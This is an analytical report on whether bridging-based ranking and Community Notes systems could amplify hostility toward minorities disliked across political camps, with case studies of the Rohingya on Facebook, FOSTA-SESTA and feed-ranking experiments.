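Czech opinion on foreigners differs by party but does not follow the left-right divide. CVVM (2025) asked whether foreigners should adapt to the Czech way of life. Roughly 80% of voters for SPD and for Stačilo, an alliance led by the Communists, wanted full adaptation, as did voters for the populist ANO and the right-wing Motorists. About 50% of voters for the center-right coalition Spolu, the liberal Pirates and the mayors' party STAN did. Expats.cz's *Half of Czechs see foreigners as a problem for the country* also reports that negative views were more common among SPD and Communist voters.

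A bridging system's score for a post hostile to foreigners in the Czech Republic would therefore depend on which divide the system detects. If it separated left from right, Communists on the left and SPD voters on the right could both approve of the post. Raters would disagree across the divide if the system instead separated supporters of populist parties from supporters of liberal ones.

### Sex workers: opinions of the trade and of the people

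None of these surveys includes a question about sex workers, so the first condition remains untested for that group. Pew's questions on minorities cover Roma, Muslims and Jews, and Eurobarometer's *Discrimination in the European Union* (2023) covers grounds such as ethnic origin, religion, age, disability and gender.

Polls on prostitution usually ask whether it is morally acceptable or should be legal, and neither question measures hostility toward the people who do it. Someone can want to abolish the trade because they believe it exploits those in it. Sweden's law follows this reasoning and punishes buying sex but not selling it. Someone can also want prostitution to be legal and still not want a sex worker living next door.

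The distinction affects what bridging would promote. Religious conservatives oppose prostitution mainly as immoral, and some feminists on the left oppose it mainly as exploitation. Both groups might approve of a post celebrating a brothel's closure, even if it left out what happened to the women who worked there. A post mocking those women would probably offend many of the feminists and so divide the raters. A poll showing that left and right both oppose prostitution would therefore help predict ratings of the first post but not the second.

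A useful poll would ask the same questions about sex workers that researchers already ask about Roma. It would ask whether respondents would accept a sex worker as a neighbor or colleague, and whether they would believe one who reported a rape. The pollster would need to publish the answers by party.

### From poll answers to ratings

A hostile note may go unpublished even when majorities on both sides view the group unfavorably. In the simplified Community Notes example, with baseline and leniency together at 0.4, a note reaches the intercept threshold of 0.40 only if its approval on the two sides averages at least 80%. The French figures for Roma in 2014 average 65%, which gives a note intercept of 0.25 if everyone with an unfavorable view of the group rates the note helpful and everyone else rates it not helpful. Under the same assumption, the Polish figures for Muslims give 0.21, so both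 notes would be well below the threshold.

Only two of the cases here clear the threshold. The AKP and CHP figures on Syrians average 88%, which gives an intercept of 0.48. If left and right in Italy averaged close to the national 85%, a note hostile to Roma would reach about 0.45. A feed that ranks posts by diverse approval has no comparable fixed threshold, since a post only has to score better than the others competing for the same place, so the French and Polish levels of hostility could be enough in such a feed.

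The same assumption makes corrections very hard to publish. Suppose only people with a favorable view of Roma rate an accurate correction about Roma as helpful. In France in 2015, that would be 56% of the left and at most a quarter of the right, which puts the intercept at about zero. Hostility on one side is enough to block a correction, and it is much more common in these surveys than hostility on both.

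The calculation probably overstates both dangers, because opinions of a group do not translate into ratings as directly as it assumes. Even within a single survey, answers depend on the situation described. In the Eurobarometer, they differed by 16 points between a colleague and a child's partner. A post or note describes a more specific situation than either question.

Respondents may also hide their prejudice, especially from an interviewer in person. If people on the left feel more pressure to sound tolerant, the gap between the sides is smaller than polls show, and hostility is more widely shared. Raters alone with their phones face less of this pressure.

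"Left" and "right" mean different things in different countries, so carrying a result from one country to another is risky. In Greece, the right views the European Union more favorably than the left does (53% to 35% in Pew's 2026 figures), while in Poland the left is more favorable. The Turkish pollster MetroPOLL, in *The Electoral Structure in Turkey*, considers the left-right scale insufficient to explain how Turks vote and sorts them into five ideological clusters instead.

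The people who rate content are not a representative sample of the public either. In the 2017 Turkish survey, 34% of respondents had a Twitter account, and 15.5% of those, or about one respondent in twenty, often used it to share political opinions. Social media users also tend to be younger than the population, which could make raters more tolerant than polls suggest. In Greece in 2016, for example, Pew found that 53% of people under 35 viewed Muslims unfavorably, compared with 75% of those aged 50 or over. But people who choose to rate a post about a minority may be those with the strongest feelings about that group, in either direction.

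Polls, like platforms, can get very few answers from the target group. Tuček (2025), who wrote up the Czech survey on Roma, notes that all but a few of its 1,640 respondents belonged to the majority population. CVVM sampled the country evenly instead of concentrating on the poor districts where many Roma live.

In the table, the left and right figures for Turkey come from CHP and AKP supporters, respectively. "At most" marks a figure calculated from the share of favorable answers.

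| Group | Country and year | Answer counted | Left | Right | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roma | France, 2014 | Unfavorable view | 54% | 76% | Yes |
| Roma | France, 2015 | Unfavorable view | At most 44% | About 75% | No, divided |
| Roma | Germany, 2014 | Unfavorable view | 31% | 51% | No, divided |
| Roma | Italy, 2014 | Unfavorable view | Probably over half | Higher than the left | Very likely |
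| Muslims | Poland, 2015 | Unfavorable view | 63% | 59% | Yes |
| Refugees | France, 2016 | Economic burden | 34% | 71% | No, divided |
| Syrians | Turkey, 2017 | Send all back after the war | 92.8% | 83.2% | Yes, on the policy |

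## Case reports: the Rohingya in Myanmar and sex workers in the United States

Surveys can show where two political camps dislike the same group, but not what happens when posts about that group spread on a platform. The best-documented case is Myanmar, where hatred of the Rohingya spread on Facebook between about 2012 and 2018. The country's two main political camps both largely treated the Rohingya as outsiders. Facebook ranked posts by predicted engagement, so the case doesn't test bridging, but the records are detailed enough to work out what a bridging system would probably have done with the same posts.

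### What spread on Facebook in Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, a country that is nearly 88% Buddhist. Most are stateless, and officials commonly call them "Bengali" to suggest that they are immigrants from Bangladesh. In 2012, violence in Rakhine drove more than 140,000 people from their homes, most of them Rohingya. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that 128,000 Rohingya and Kaman, another Muslim minority, were still confined to camps and displacement sites.

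The internet reached most of Myanmar during the same years. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) studied Facebook's role in its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned. Less than 1% of the population had a smartphone or home internet in 2009. By January 2018, Myanmar had about 20 million internet users and the same number of Facebook users. Most new phones came with Facebook already installed, and shop owners commonly set up accounts for their customers. BSR found that many of these new users struggled to tell real news from false.

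In August 2018 Reuters reported finding more than 1,000 posts, comments and images on Facebook attacking Rohingya or other Muslims. Some called them dogs or maggots, some urged their extermination, and some had been online for as long as six years. Quartz describes racist political cartoons, falsified images and staged news reports that went viral. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, 2023) recounts how a rumor spread on Facebook in 2014 that two Muslim men in Mandalay had raped a young Buddhist woman. A mob gathered outside the accused men's teashop, and two people died in the clashes that followed.

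Quartz names the ultranationalist monk Ashin Wirathu as the most notable source of the propaganda, along with government and military accounts. BSR found that prejudice was also common among teachers, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities, and that Facebook helped them spread it. Many of the people sharing this material therefore already had their followers' trust.

The military also used Facebook covertly for years to spread hate propaganda and false news, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's summary of an October 2018 New York Times investigation. The Times reported that as many as 700 people worked on the operation, some of them running pages that appeared to be about pop stars or other celebrities. In September 2017, according to the same investigation, military intelligence used Facebook Messenger to warn Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, and to warn Muslims that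 Buddhists were.

By then the worst violence had begun. On 25 August 2017 the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), a small armed group, attacked a military base and up to 30 security outposts, killing twelve security personnel. Within hours the security forces began what the authorities called "clearance operations" against the whole Rohingya population of northern Rakhine. The UN mission found that nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh by mid-August 2018 and that fire and other deliberate destruction had damaged or leveled at least 392 villages. It considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. At the height of the operations, Min Aung Hlaing, the military's commander-in-chief, wrote on Facebook that the "Bengali problem" was an "unfinished job".

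Sources disagree about how much Facebook contributed. The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, said in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role", as Time reported. The mission's later report used the milder word "significant", according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). BSR considered the relationship between posts and offline harm not fully understood, and cautioned against letting attention to Facebook distract from the government and the military. BSR kept editorial control of its study, but Facebook paid for it, and the title of Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) calls the result "anodyne". The dispute matters less for bridging than for Facebook's liability, because there were many such posts and many users welcomed them, whether or not the posts caused killings.

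### What Facebook did

Facebook already had rules against hate speech and incitement. People whom BSR interviewed in Myanmar thought the rules were mostly fine but that Facebook wasn't enforcing them well enough. According to Reuters, only two people who could read Burmese were reviewing problematic posts in early 2015. By August 2018, Facebook reported 60 reviewers with Myanmar language skills, about one for every 330,000 users, and it planned to have at least 100 by the end of the year.

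Automatic detection started late as well. Facebook itself found 13% of the content it removed as hate speech in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, and 52% in the second quarter of 2018. In the third quarter it took action on about 64,000 pieces of content, according to Facebook (2018). Nobody outside the company knew the total amount of hate speech, so these figures can't show how much Facebook missed.

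Facebook treated false stories differently. Until July 2018, it usually showed them lower in the feed rather than removing them. It then changed its policy to allow the removal of false claims that contribute to violence. The new policy would have covered the Mandalay rumor, which had spread four years earlier.

In August 2018 Facebook removed 18 accounts, 52 pages and one Instagram account, and banned 20 individuals and organizations, including Min Aung Hlaing. Some of the pages had posed as independent sources of news and opinion while promoting the military's messages. Facebook said almost 12 million people had followed the accounts and pages it removed. In November, writing for the company in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted BSR's conclusion that Facebook had not been "doing enough" before 2018.

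Amnesty International's *Myanmar* (2022), which announced a longer report, blames the ranking system as well as the poor moderation. Amnesty concluded that Facebook's algorithms were "supercharging" the spread of anti-Rohingya content and that the company knew or should have known it. Part of its evidence is an internal Facebook document from August 2019, in which an employee wrote that optimizing for engagement was a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform. That document concerns Facebook worldwide. Only the company could measure how many views of a particular post in Myanmar came from its recommendations and how many came from people seeking the post out.

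Stray and colleagues cite further evidence for this. When Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political content, bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content decreased, and "anger" reactions fell by more than half. A different ranking rule could therefore plausibly have slowed the hatred in Myanmar. But removing an incentive to provoke people differs from rewarding content that opposing camps approve of, so the two changes may not have the same results.

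### How far the political camps shared the hostility

Two camps dominated politics in Myanmar during these years. The Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP), led by former military officers, governed from 2011 to 2016. Aung San Suu Kyi's party, the National League for Democracy (NLD), won the 2015 election by a landslide and governed until 2021. Throughout, the constitution let the military run its own affairs and gave it a quarter of the seats in parliament and control of three ministries, including defense and home affairs.

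In 2012 President Thein Sein of the USDP proposed sending the Rohingya to refugee camps or to other countries. The Rohingya could vote in 2010, but the authorities revoked that right before the 2015 election. Also in 2015, parliament passed four laws "protecting" race and religion, which a Buddhist nationalist organization had proposed. One allowed local authorities to make women wait 36 months between births, and BSR notes concerns that it was aimed at Muslims.

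The NLD's record is more mixed. It opposed the race and religion laws, and Buddhist nationalists attacked it as too friendly to Muslims. But it ran no Muslim candidates in 2015, and once in office it asked foreign diplomats not to use the word "Rohingya". After a first wave of army attacks on Rohingya villages in 2016, a government commission led by a vice-president who was a former general cleared the security forces of wrongdoing. Suu Kyi's office dismissed reports of sexual violence as "fake rape". Human Rights Watch notes that her government summarily rejected the UN mission's findings in 2018. In December 2019 she went to The Hague to defend Myanmar against the charge of genocide, and large crowds at home rallied in her support.

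Some of this may have been caution toward an army the NLD didn't control. But while fear of the army could explain silence, it explains less well why a government would volunteer to deny the accusations or why civilians would rally to cheer the denial. Most of this is evidence about leaders, though, and the rallies show only the feelings of those who attended. A poll of each party's voters, like the one Istanbul Bilgi University conducted about Syrians in Turkey, would be much better evidence.

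People in both camps widely believed that the Rohingya were foreigners with no claim to citizenship, and both camps tended to disbelieve accounts of the army's crimes against them. Nothing in the record suggests that most NLD supporters wanted the Rohingya killed. A post calling the Rohingya illegal immigrants would probably have won approval in both camps, but a post urging people to shoot them might well have won less.

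### Two ways of dividing the users

Suppose Facebook had ranked posts by diverse approval in 2017. The table compares dividing users into military supporters and democrats with dividing them into Buddhists and Muslims. The approval rates are invented, on the assumption that a third of users support the military and 5% are Muslim, BSR's figure for the Muslim share of the population. For simplicity, everyone else counts as Buddhist, and a post's score is the lower of the two sides' approval rates.

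| Post | Military's supporters | Democrats | Score | Buddhists | Muslims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that all Rohingya are illegal immigrants | 90% | 75% | 75 | 84% | 5% | 5 |
| Attack on the NLD as too soft on Muslims | 70% | 10% | 10 | 31% | 5% | 5 |
| Appeal by monks and imams not to believe a rumor | 40% | 65% | 40 | 55% | 85% | 55 |
| Rohingya survivor's account of a burned village | 3% | 15% | 3 | 7% | 90% | 7 |

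When the algorithm bridges the political division, the claim about illegal immigrants ranks first by a wide margin. The attack on the NLD would rank lower, as bridging's designers intend, because it angers one side. But that would leave the anti-Rohingya claim with less competition for space in the feed. Nationalists who attacked both the NLD and the Rohingya would have had a reason to stop attacking the NLD and concentrate on the Rohingya.

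Bridging across the religious division gives a much better result. The claim about the Rohingya drops to the bottom, level with the attack on the NLD, and the joint appeal for calm comes first. A rumor like the one in Mandalay would also have ranked low if enough Muslims had seen and rejected it. Peacebuilders would probably want to bridge this division, because people were being attacked along religious lines.

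The survivor's account does badly both times. Most Buddhists in the example reject it, although it best informs readers about what the army was doing. In 2017, burying such accounts might have mattered as much as promoting hostile posts, because the government would have found it harder to reassure a public that believed the survivors.

Facebook would have had to impose the religious division itself, because software that looks for the main line of disagreement would be unlikely to pick out a group making up one user in twenty (see the section on theory). The software might have missed the division between military and democrats too. The military was also fighting armed groups from several ethnic minorities, including the Kachin and Shan, so users might have split along ethnic lines.

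Bridging an ethnic division would not have helped the Rohingya much. The UN mission found that Rakhine men, and in some places civilians from other minorities, joined the army in attacking Rohingya villages. Many Rakhine also had grievances against the central state. A post hostile to the Rohingya could therefore have bridged the gap between the Bamar majority and the Rakhine, who distrusted them.

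Even dividing users by religion might not have protected the Rohingya, because other Muslims would have had to speak for them. Muslim communities in Yangon, Mandalay and elsewhere have a different history and, in many cases, citizenship. Some of their members might have avoided defending a group that most of the country regarded as foreign. And if Buddhists and Muslims shared a prejudice against a third group, such as gay people, a post attacking that group could have scored well under the same division.

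### How people in Myanmar used Facebook

The table also assumes that every post receives honest ratings from a fair cross-section of both sides. BSR's description of how people in Myanmar used Facebook makes this unlikely.

Most people passed a post on by copying its text into a new post instead of using the "share" button. A bridging score belongs to a particular post, so each copy would have started with no ratings. Muslims might have rejected the original decisively while copies circulated among Buddhists with too few ratings to show any disagreement. A system would have had to recognize the copies and combine their ratings, which is harder when people alter the text or spell it differently.

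Many people also used between two and six accounts at once. If each of the 700 people in the military's operation had done the same, they would have controlled between 1,400 and 4,200 accounts. That many accounts can easily manipulate engagement ranking, where any reaction helps, but bridging is harder to manipulate because the accounts have to appear to belong to both sides. Still, the military had already spent years building pages with no apparent link to it, and accounts that behaved like ordinary NLD supporters on every other subject could have supplied the approval needed from the NLD's side.

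Bridging would not have affected some of the most dangerous messages. The warnings that military intelligence sent to Buddhists and Muslims in September 2017 went through Messenger, which delivers private messages without ranking them. In a public feed, a bridging system that rewarded approval from both Buddhists and Muslims would have scored these warnings low, because each would have alarmed one group and insulted the other.

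The Rohingya could have contributed few ratings. If Muslims had used Facebook at the same rate as everyone else, they would have made up about one million of its 20 million users, and the Rohingya only part of that million. The Rohingya probably used it at a lower rate, because the authorities kept many of them in camps, restricted their movement and had shut them out of the local university since 2012. BSR also found a 30% gap in phone ownership between men and women across Myanmar, which would have made reactions from Rohingya women even scarcer.

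BSR reports that harassment made minorities and activists censor themselves online. Quartz reports that Rohingya activists also complained that Facebook was removing their posts. A content rule can thus remove the target group's account of events while leaving the hostile posts up, especially when few reviewers know the language and context.

The violence then forced most of the remaining raters out of the country. A system that counted only users in Myanmar would have lost the reactions of the nearly 725,000 people who fled to Bangladesh. Many of them also lost internet access after the Bangladeshi government ordered phone companies in September 2019 to restrict service in the camps. As the army drove out more Rohingya, a bridging system would have recorded fewer objections to posts that justified the expulsions.

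### After the 2021 coup

On 1 February 2021 the military overthrew the NLD government. Stray and colleagues point out that the same military groups that had used Facebook to incite violence then restricted it to hold back opposition to the coup. Later that month Facebook banned the military from its platforms altogether.

The coup also changed what the democrats said about the Rohingya. Ousted lawmakers and their allies formed the rival National Unity Government. In June 2021 it published a policy position on the Rohingya, calling them by that name. The rival government promised them justice and a new citizenship law based on birth in Myanmar or descent from its citizens. It also promised to abolish the National Verification Card, which most Rohingya had refused because they thought it would fix their status as foreigners. The UN mission had described meetings at which officials told villagers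 to take the card or leave the country.

If the democrats' supporters moved with their leaders, the political division would now give a different result. In the invented example, if approval of the claim about illegal immigrants fell from 75% to 30% among democrats and stayed at 90% among the military's supporters, its score would drop from 75 to 30, below the appeal by monks and imams, even though the algorithm and the two sides were the same. A test of a bridging system in a particular country can therefore go out of date when political alliances change, and such a change can just as easily raise a hostile claim's score.

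It is unclear how far opinion moved. Some activists publicly apologized to the Rohingya after the coup, when the army was shooting protesters and its denials had become harder to believe. But the new government also wanted foreign recognition, which gave it a reason to disown the NLD's record, and its statement can't show what ordinary supporters thought. In Rakhine State, hostility toward the Rohingya persisted on both sides of the fighting. In 2024 rights groups accused both the junta's forces and the Arakan Army, the ethnic Rakhine force fighting them, of killing Rohingya civilians.

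The Gambia brought a case against Myanmar before the International Court of Justice in November 2019 under the Genocide Convention, as Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* recounts. Suu Kyi went to The Hague to contest it, and the case is still associated with her government's denials, although the junta has since taken over the defense. The court dismissed Myanmar's preliminary objections in July 2022 and held hearings on the merits in January 2026. The case concerns the state's responsibility, so it will not settle what Facebook's ranking contributed.

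### Posts about Syrian refugees in Lebanon

In Myanmar, the idea that a bridging system could overlook a target group depends on a guess about which divide it would find. Lebanon offers more direct evidence about such divides. *Analysing refugee-host community narratives on social media* (Lefton, Morrison and colleagues, 2019) draws on about 2.6 million tweets and 14,734 Facebook posts and comments about Syrian refugees, collected in January 2019. Based on who followed whom, Twitter users clustered by politics and religious community, not by attitude to refugees. The cluster of Lebanese politicians, journalists and celebrities contained both friendly and hostile voices. A Facebook post asking whether displaced Syrians should return "today" or after a solution in Syria drew 1,300 comments, most of which simply answered "today". A system that took the Twitter clusters as its sides might therefore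 have found approval for such a post in several of them. But the study didn't measure approval by cluster, and the researchers warn that their Facebook sample may be biased. Sympathy for refugees was also widespread, especially after a storm flooded their camps. After a Lebanese politician's murder in 2024, anti-refugee posts came from rival political groups, but in very unequal amounts. According to an analysis reported by TIMEP (2024), supporters of one Christian party produced 42% of the anti-refugee content, pro-Hezbollah accounts 14% and supporters of a second Christian party 7%.

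### FOSTA-SESTA: agreement framed as protection

Unlike the Rohingya and the Syrians in Lebanon, who faced open hostility, sex workers in the United States lost much of their online presence through a law that its supporters presented as a way to protect people. The law, known as FOSTA-SESTA after the House and Senate bills it combined, took effect in April 2018. It removed part of the legal immunity that websites have for what their users post, so that states and victims could take action against sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases.

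Sex trafficking means using force, fraud or coercion to make someone sell sex, or involving a minor in selling sex. The law's supporters wanted to stop websites from profiting from it, and their main target was Backpage, a classified advertising site where traffickers had advertised children. But the new crime covered prostitution in general, including advertisements by adults who had chosen the work. Many sites decided not to risk prosecution. Craigslist, for example, closed its entire personal ads section within days of the Senate vote.

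The House passed the bill by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2. The two senators who voted against it were Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican. Even if all 25 House opponents had belonged to one party, they would have cast only about a seventh of that party's votes. The bill would have scored extremely well on any measure of diverse approval that treats the two parties as the sides.

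The law's benefits were harder to find. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that prosecutors had charged anyone with the new crime in only one case as of March 2021. No victim had yet won damages under the relevant provision. Prosecutors told the GAO that they had succeeded with older charges such as racketeering and money laundering, and that the law was still fairly new. The authorities had seized Backpage under existing laws five days before the president signed the bill.

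The GAO also found that the market had moved to many smaller sites, some hosted abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence and tips about trafficking. These findings count against the law by its supporters' own standards, but they concern enforcement. The GAO did not set out to measure how sex workers were faring.

The best-known source on how losing websites affected sex workers is *Erased* (2020), a study by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf for Hacking//Hustling, a collective of sex workers and their allies. They surveyed 98 sex workers online and 38 others who mostly worked on the street. About 72% of the online group said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Sex workers had used websites to find clients without going onto the street, check who those clients were and warn each other about dangerous ones, so losing the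 sites could plausibly cause both problems.

The survey is better evidence of how the law could do harm than of how much harm it did, because it can't show how common these problems were. The respondents volunteered, and many probably heard about the survey through networks that opposed the law. Those networks are likely to miss people controlled by traffickers, whom the law was meant to help. Respondents also had to remember what their lives were like before April 2018, and there was no comparison group. Since Backpage closed in the same week that the law took effect, the survey can't separate the effects of the two events.

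Voting in Congress differs from rating posts on a platform. Members of Congress vote under their own names and under pressure from party leaders, and few would want to explain a vote that an opponent could describe as siding with traffickers. Someone rating a post in private has less to fear. Members also vote on a whole bill, whereas raters can approve of one claim about trafficking and reject another. FOSTA-SESTA did need some support from both parties, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes and Republicans held only 51 seats. But it needed only nine votes from the other side and received far more.

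The case is still useful because the supporters didn't need to dislike sex workers. The first of the four conditions for a hostile item to get through is that both sides view the target group negatively, but an item can also harm a group when both sides mean well and neither knows much about how the group lives. A post saying that closing a website had rescued children from traffickers could win sincere approval from left and right, even if it exaggerated the number of rescues and left out what happened to the adults who had worked through the site. A content rule against slurs wouldn't catch it.

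Sex workers would have difficulty correcting such a post. They are a small share of users, and because selling sex is illegal in nearly all of the country, speaking from experience can lead to arrest or the loss of their children or housing. Keeping raters anonymous would lower that risk. But most of the people rating a correction would still be those who had liked the original post, and many of them could see a note defending the website as a defense of trafficking.

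## Controlled experiments and rating studies

Neither the hate campaign in Myanmar nor FOSTA-SESTA involved a bridging system, but Facebook did once test diverse approval on comments. The result is the main evidence that bridging filters out harm. *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (Thorburn and Ovadya, Nieman Lab, 2023) describes the test, which was revealed in internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen in 2021. Comments with positive engagement from diverse audiences were of higher quality, and users were "much less likely" to report them for bullying, hate or inciting violence.

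### What user reports measure

The article doesn't give the number of comments, the countries or how Facebook decided that an audience was diverse. It also describes a difference between comments, which is weaker evidence than a change in what people saw after Facebook altered the ranking. People of all kinds like comments congratulating someone on a new baby and have no reason to report them. Enough comments like that would produce the same finding even if diverse approval couldn't separate a hateful comment about migrants from a fair one.

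User reports are also a poor measure of shared hostility, because they only count comments that someone sees, objects to and reports. Suppose 5,000 people on the left and 5,000 on the right see each of two comments, and 1% of the people a comment attacks report it. An insult aimed at left-wing voters gets 50 reports. An equally vicious comment about a minority that makes up 3% of the viewers gets three, if nobody outside the group reports it. By this measure the second comment is 94% less harmful, and members of the minority would have to report it at nearly 17 times the 1% rate to close the gap.

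Reports are also not an independent check on the bridging score, because both come from the reactions of the same users. A comment that most people on both sides like will usually have few reports. The finding is reasonable evidence that diverse approval screens out comments that one political camp finds abusive. But comments hostile to a group that both camps dislike could have scored well without changing the overall result, especially if they were a small share of all comments. Reports can even make the target group's own comments look harmful in the data, for example if hostile users report a Roma woman's account of discrimination.

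Under its guidelines on reduced distribution, Meta also demotes comments that it predicts people will hide or report, including those that resemble comments users have often reported. A slur that few people report could escape this demotion too.

Counting what Facebook removed would not have been a better measure. Gizmodo describes a 2019 document in which Facebook employees estimated that the company had acted on only about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. A sounder test would have people who know the language and the target group judge a random sample of the comments with the highest diverse approval.

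A later paper by Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, used data on 70 million links shared on Facebook. It also found that a simple form of bridging could, on average, raise the quality of the websites behind the top-ranked links, but that it could push down links about controversial topics. Where left and right argue about migrants, this would rank both attacks on migrants and defenses of them lower. But if both sides dislike migrants, attacks on them don't divide left and right and could keep their rank.

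Milli and colleagues suggest that bridging may need to work differently by topic. Ranking links only against others on the same topic would stop contested subjects from disappearing. But the top link about Roma would still be the one both sides liked best, which could be the most hostile.

### The Birdwatch survey experiment

The 2022 Birdwatch study tested the effect of notes on what people believed, which user reports cannot measure. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Twitter users in several waves. They measured helpfulness by showing respondents a randomly selected note and asking for their opinion of it. To test whether notes informed people, they randomly assigned some respondents to see a note with a post, then compared how many in each condition agreed with statements summarizing the post's claims.

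The bridging model did better than Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". The researchers considered the notes' effect on people's beliefs comparable to that of professional fact-checks. In a further test on Twitter itself, people who saw a note were significantly less likely to share or like the post.

This is good evidence that bridging can select useful corrections, but the experiment used a drop in agreement with a post as its measure of better understanding, which works only if the post is misleading. Suppose a truthful post reports that police beat a Roma man, and a false note, popular with both sides, claims that he attacked them first. People who see the note will probably agree less with the post. This would count as a success unless someone had separately established that the post was true. Nothing suggests that this happened often in the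 American pilot, but it could happen where prejudice makes the false note more believable than the post.

When the researchers in this study asked people whether a post was accurate, they missed substantial effects that appeared when they asked about its claims. Someone who has read a correction might therefore call a post about Roma and welfare fraud inaccurate but still believe that most Roma cheat. A survey that tests bridging on content about minorities would need to ask about the belief directly.

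The pilot also collected too few ratings per note to show much about a small group's opinion. In its first 45 weeks, 7,544 raters gave about 160,000 ratings to 15,368 notes, or roughly ten per note. A group that made up 3% of the raters and was as active as everyone else would have supplied about one rating for every three notes, so most notes would have had no rating from the group.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

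*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which tested five ways of changing people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds over six months around the 2024 American presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first posts in their feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the five methods or to a control group whose feeds stayed the same. They analyzed data from 9,386 people who had completed at least one survey and kept the extension for at least a week.

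The main outcome was affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other one. Participants rated each party's voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and reported how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The researchers combined these answers into an index. Across all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant change.

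| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarization (standard deviations) | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | No |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, stereotypes and similar content | −0.042 | Yes |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that cut against party stereotypes | −0.020 | No |
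| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | No |
| Add News | Added posts from reliable news outlets across the spectrum | −0.044 | Yes |

The gap between the ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, from an average of around 40. This part of the index was not significant at the 5% level by itself. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone. They couldn't change feeds on phones, and politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently for a few thousand people. The differences between the rankers' estimated effects are too small to put them in order with confidence. Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect, but its true effect could be as large as the average of all five.

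"Bridging" in the first two rankers' names refers to how a post is written. They don't measure approval from opposing sides, so their results provide little evidence about bridging in the sense used here. Diverse Approval is much closer to that sense.

#### How Diverse Approval chose posts

Diverse Approval cites Community Notes, Polis and Facebook's comment test as precedents, and links to the leaked document that describes the test. It had no record of how Republicans and Democrats reacted to each post, so it used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to predict their reactions. The prompt asked the model to score from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average member of each party would find the post. A post needed a score of at least 3 for both parties, and the lower score decided its priority.

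The ranker replaced every post about political or social issues in the main feed with one from a prepared list of sources, and added more if such posts made up less than 15% of the feed. The sources included news outlets with little political slant, civil society groups, state governors and national legislators. From mid-November, the designers also screened out local politics by asking the language model whether a post would interest a national audience.

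This design differs from an ordinary bridging system in three ways that affect how it would treat a minority.

- The choice of sources removed much of the danger before any scoring took place. A hostile post by a stranger would disappear from the feed with the other political posts, and it could return only if its author was on the list. The experiment therefore can't show how well diverse approval alone would screen the posts of a whole platform.
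- The score had no place for the target group's own reaction. In the examples in the section on theory, a small group's objections lowered an item's score slightly. Here they could lower it only if the language model took them into account when it predicted what an average Republican or Democrat would like.
- A language model might rate an openly hateful post lower than real party supporters would, because its developers train it to avoid such content. That would make this ranker safer than one based on actual likes. It might equally overlook a polite falsehood about immigrants. The designers didn't systematically validate the scores, so neither possibility has much evidence behind it.

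#### What the surveys asked

None of the survey outcomes measured attitudes toward minorities. The researchers found no effect on "intergroup empathy", but they measured it by asking participants only whether they found it difficult to see things from the opposing party's point of view and whether it was important to try. The questions come from earlier research on empathy between groups in the context of immigration, but as used in the Challenge they would not have detected any change in how people felt about immigrants.

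Partisan hostility can fall while hostility toward a third group stays the same or even rises. Two parties can warm to each other because they have stopped fighting over immigrants and started blaming them together, and the index would record this as an improvement. The researchers found a small rise in general trust, 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which counts slightly against this explanation. But people can trust "most people" a little more and still distrust a particular minority.

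Challenging Stereotypes used baseline survey answers about nine issues, including immigration and racism against Black Americans, to choose posts for each participant. Asking the same questions again at the end would have shown whether any of the rankers had changed people's views, but the study did not do this.

The quizzes on current events also asked participants whether several headlines were true, including a false one claiming that Ohio police had found some credible reports of Haitian immigrants harming pets. That headline belonged to a set from September 2024, when people were still joining, so the answers probably can't show the rankers' effects. A similar headline in the final survey would have tested whether people in the Diverse Approval group had become more or less likely to believe a rumor about a minority.

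The only results broken down by minority status compare white participants with everyone else. The researchers asked whether people had recently had a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Across all the rankers, the combined score worsened by about 0.03 standard deviations among white participants and 0.05 among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison groups Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans together and gives no separate figures for immigrants, Muslims or gay people. A group that makes up 3% of the sample could have had a much worse experience without visibly changing either number.

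#### The other rankers

Challenging Stereotypes shows how an attempt to reduce division can unintentionally favor hostile posts. Its designers instructed a language model to find posts that contradict what people expect of each party. Their examples of suitable content included a well-known liberal expressing skepticism about immigration and a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans. Other examples had the opposite slant, such as supporters of Donald Trump opposing white supremacists at a rally.

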